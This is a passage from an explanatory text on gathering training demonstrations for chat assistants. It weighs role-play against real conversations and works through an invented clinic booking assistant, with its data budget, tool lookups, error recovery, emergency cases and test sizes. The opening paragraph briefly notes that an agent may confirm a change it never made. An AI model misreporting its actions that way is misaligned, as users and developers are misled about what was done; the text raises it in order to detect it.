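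Automatic checks of outcomes have the opposite weakness. In the customer-service test of Zhou and colleagues, a program compared the final state of the database with the expected one. Participants judged the task successful in 70.6 percent of the conversations that the program scored as failures. Sometimes the agent had found another acceptable solution or had rightly refused a request that company policy did not allow. But customers can't see the database, so they may also be satisfied when the agent confirms a change it never made. To tell these cases apart, a developer has to check both the conversation and the database.

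### When role-play is still the best source

Role-play is most useful when real conversations don't exist or when it would be wrong to wait for them. A new product has no users yet. When an assistant gets a new tool, such as the ability to cancel orders, old logs don't show people asking for it or the assistant using it well. And a company shouldn't let people having heart attacks rely on an untested assistant just to learn what they type.

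Zhou and colleagues used role-play for this kind of reason. They wanted to know how an agent that could book and cancel flights would cope with people. Participants received a customer's situation, such as needing a one-way flight from New York to Seattle, and negotiated with the agent over an invented database, so its mistakes affected no real bookings. The researchers also repeated all 165 tasks with three separate groups, which showed how much people playing the same customer differ. Labat and colleagues' customer-service study had a similar advantage, because a company would not let its staff be rude to real customers just to collect examples.

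In cases like these, the person playing the assistant should have the same information and tools as the finished system, and the developer should replace role-played requests with real ones as they become available. Role-play is a poor choice for everyday questions that thousands of people already ask a chatbot. It is also a poor way to measure how often something happens, because the researchers set the frequency when they write the scenarios.

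### An invented example: a clinic's appointment assistant

Suppose a clinic with 20 doctors wants a chat assistant that can book, move and cancel appointments. It has never offered chat, and it can pay for 5,000 demonstrations. The assistant will have four tools, which find a patient's appointments, list free times, change a booking, and pass the conversation to the front desk. The clinic might divide the budget like this:

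| Who asks | Demonstrations |
|---|---|
| Patients who need an appointment, in a chat that receptionists answer | 2,000 |
| Patients describing a booking problem they had in the past year | 1,000 |
| Staff acting out emergencies, system failures and other rare cases | 900 |
| Patients and staff, continuing after a mistake by an early version | 600 |
| Patients in a supervised trial, where the assistant did badly | 500 |

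The first group, patients, gets the largest share of the conversations because their needs are real. The chat window asks their permission to use the conversation for training and tells them that a receptionist is answering. Deceiving people about who reads their medical worries would be hard to justify. But patients who know a person is answering will write longer, more polite messages than they would to a machine, as telecom customers did in Gnewuch and colleagues' study. The clinic can have a model shorten a quarter of the opening messages, in the style of Zhang and Yu's rewritten travel request, "paris next month. flights hotels?" It leaves the rest unchanged, because training on only one style made Zhang and Yu's model worse. The clinic also replaces names and other identifying details before training.

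Receptionists write the first 1,000 replies themselves, since no model yet has information about how the clinic works. After that they edit drafts from a model trained on those replies. A nurse writes every reply that involves symptoms. To keep the replies consistent, the clinic agrees beforehand on rules for cases such as late cancellations, and a second person checks the replies against those rules.

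The writer may look things up only on a screen with the assistant's four tools. She may not open the medical record or rely on her memory that a certain patient always wants Dr. Okafor. Each lookup and its result go into the demonstration as text before the reply, so that the model learns to check the calendar instead of guessing free times.

A receptionist who writes the assistant's replies can tell when they should express uncertainty, because for questions about appointments the assistant has only the information on her screen. When a patient types "need to move thurs" and the tool shows two appointments on Thursday, a blood test at 9:10 and a doctor's visit at 3:40, she asks which one. When another patient asks whether the doctor is running late, which no tool shows, she replies that the assistant can't see that and gives the front desk's number. The labeler in the example of the 100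 obscure towns had no way to tell which answers the model had already learned.

Demonstrations can also show how to recover from errors. For example, a patient asks to move an appointment to Wednesday, and an early version of the assistant moves it to Tuesday. A receptionist takes over from that point, and the mistake stays in the conversation. She checks the free times, says plainly that the assistant chose the wrong day, and books Wednesday before she releases the Tuesday slot, so that the patient always has an appointment. She writes "Your appointment is now on Wednesday" only after the tool has confirmed it. During training, the developers leave the assistant's mistake out of the loss, so that the model learns the correction without learning the error.

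The 900 acted cases include people who mention chest pain while asking for an appointment next week. The nurse tells them to call emergency services now before discussing bookings. Staff also act out similar messages that are not emergencies, such as a request for a routine checkup a year after a heart attack, because the model might otherwise learn to send everyone who mentions their heart to the hospital.

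In the live test, the clinic randomly assigns patients who open the chat to the assistant or to a receptionist, and the assistant can hand over to a receptionist at any time. Two days later, someone who doesn't know which group each patient was in calls to ask what the patient had needed, and checks whether the calendar matches. The caller also contacts patients who left the chat without an appointment, since they may have given up. The clinic relies on these checks rather than on satisfaction ratings.

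The clinic decides in advance what would count as failure. Suppose receptionists get 95 percent of requests right, and the clinic would withdraw an assistant that got only 92 percent right. With 200 patients in each group, the standard error of the difference is about 2.5 percentage points, so a gap of 3 points could easily be chance. With 1,000 in each group, the standard error is about 1.1 points, and the same gap would be fairly convincing. The clinic should also have staff act as patients with the finished assistant. If the assistant does well with staff but badly with real patients, as System 3 did with Pittsburgh's bus riders, the role-played requests are a likely cause.

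This test can't show whether the assistant handles emergencies, because too few will occur. An assistant that misses one emergency in 100 would still have about a 5 percent chance of handling 300 without a miss, and a booking chat might not see 300 in years. To test emergencies, the clinic has to keep asking its staff to role-play them, using cases that were not in the training data.
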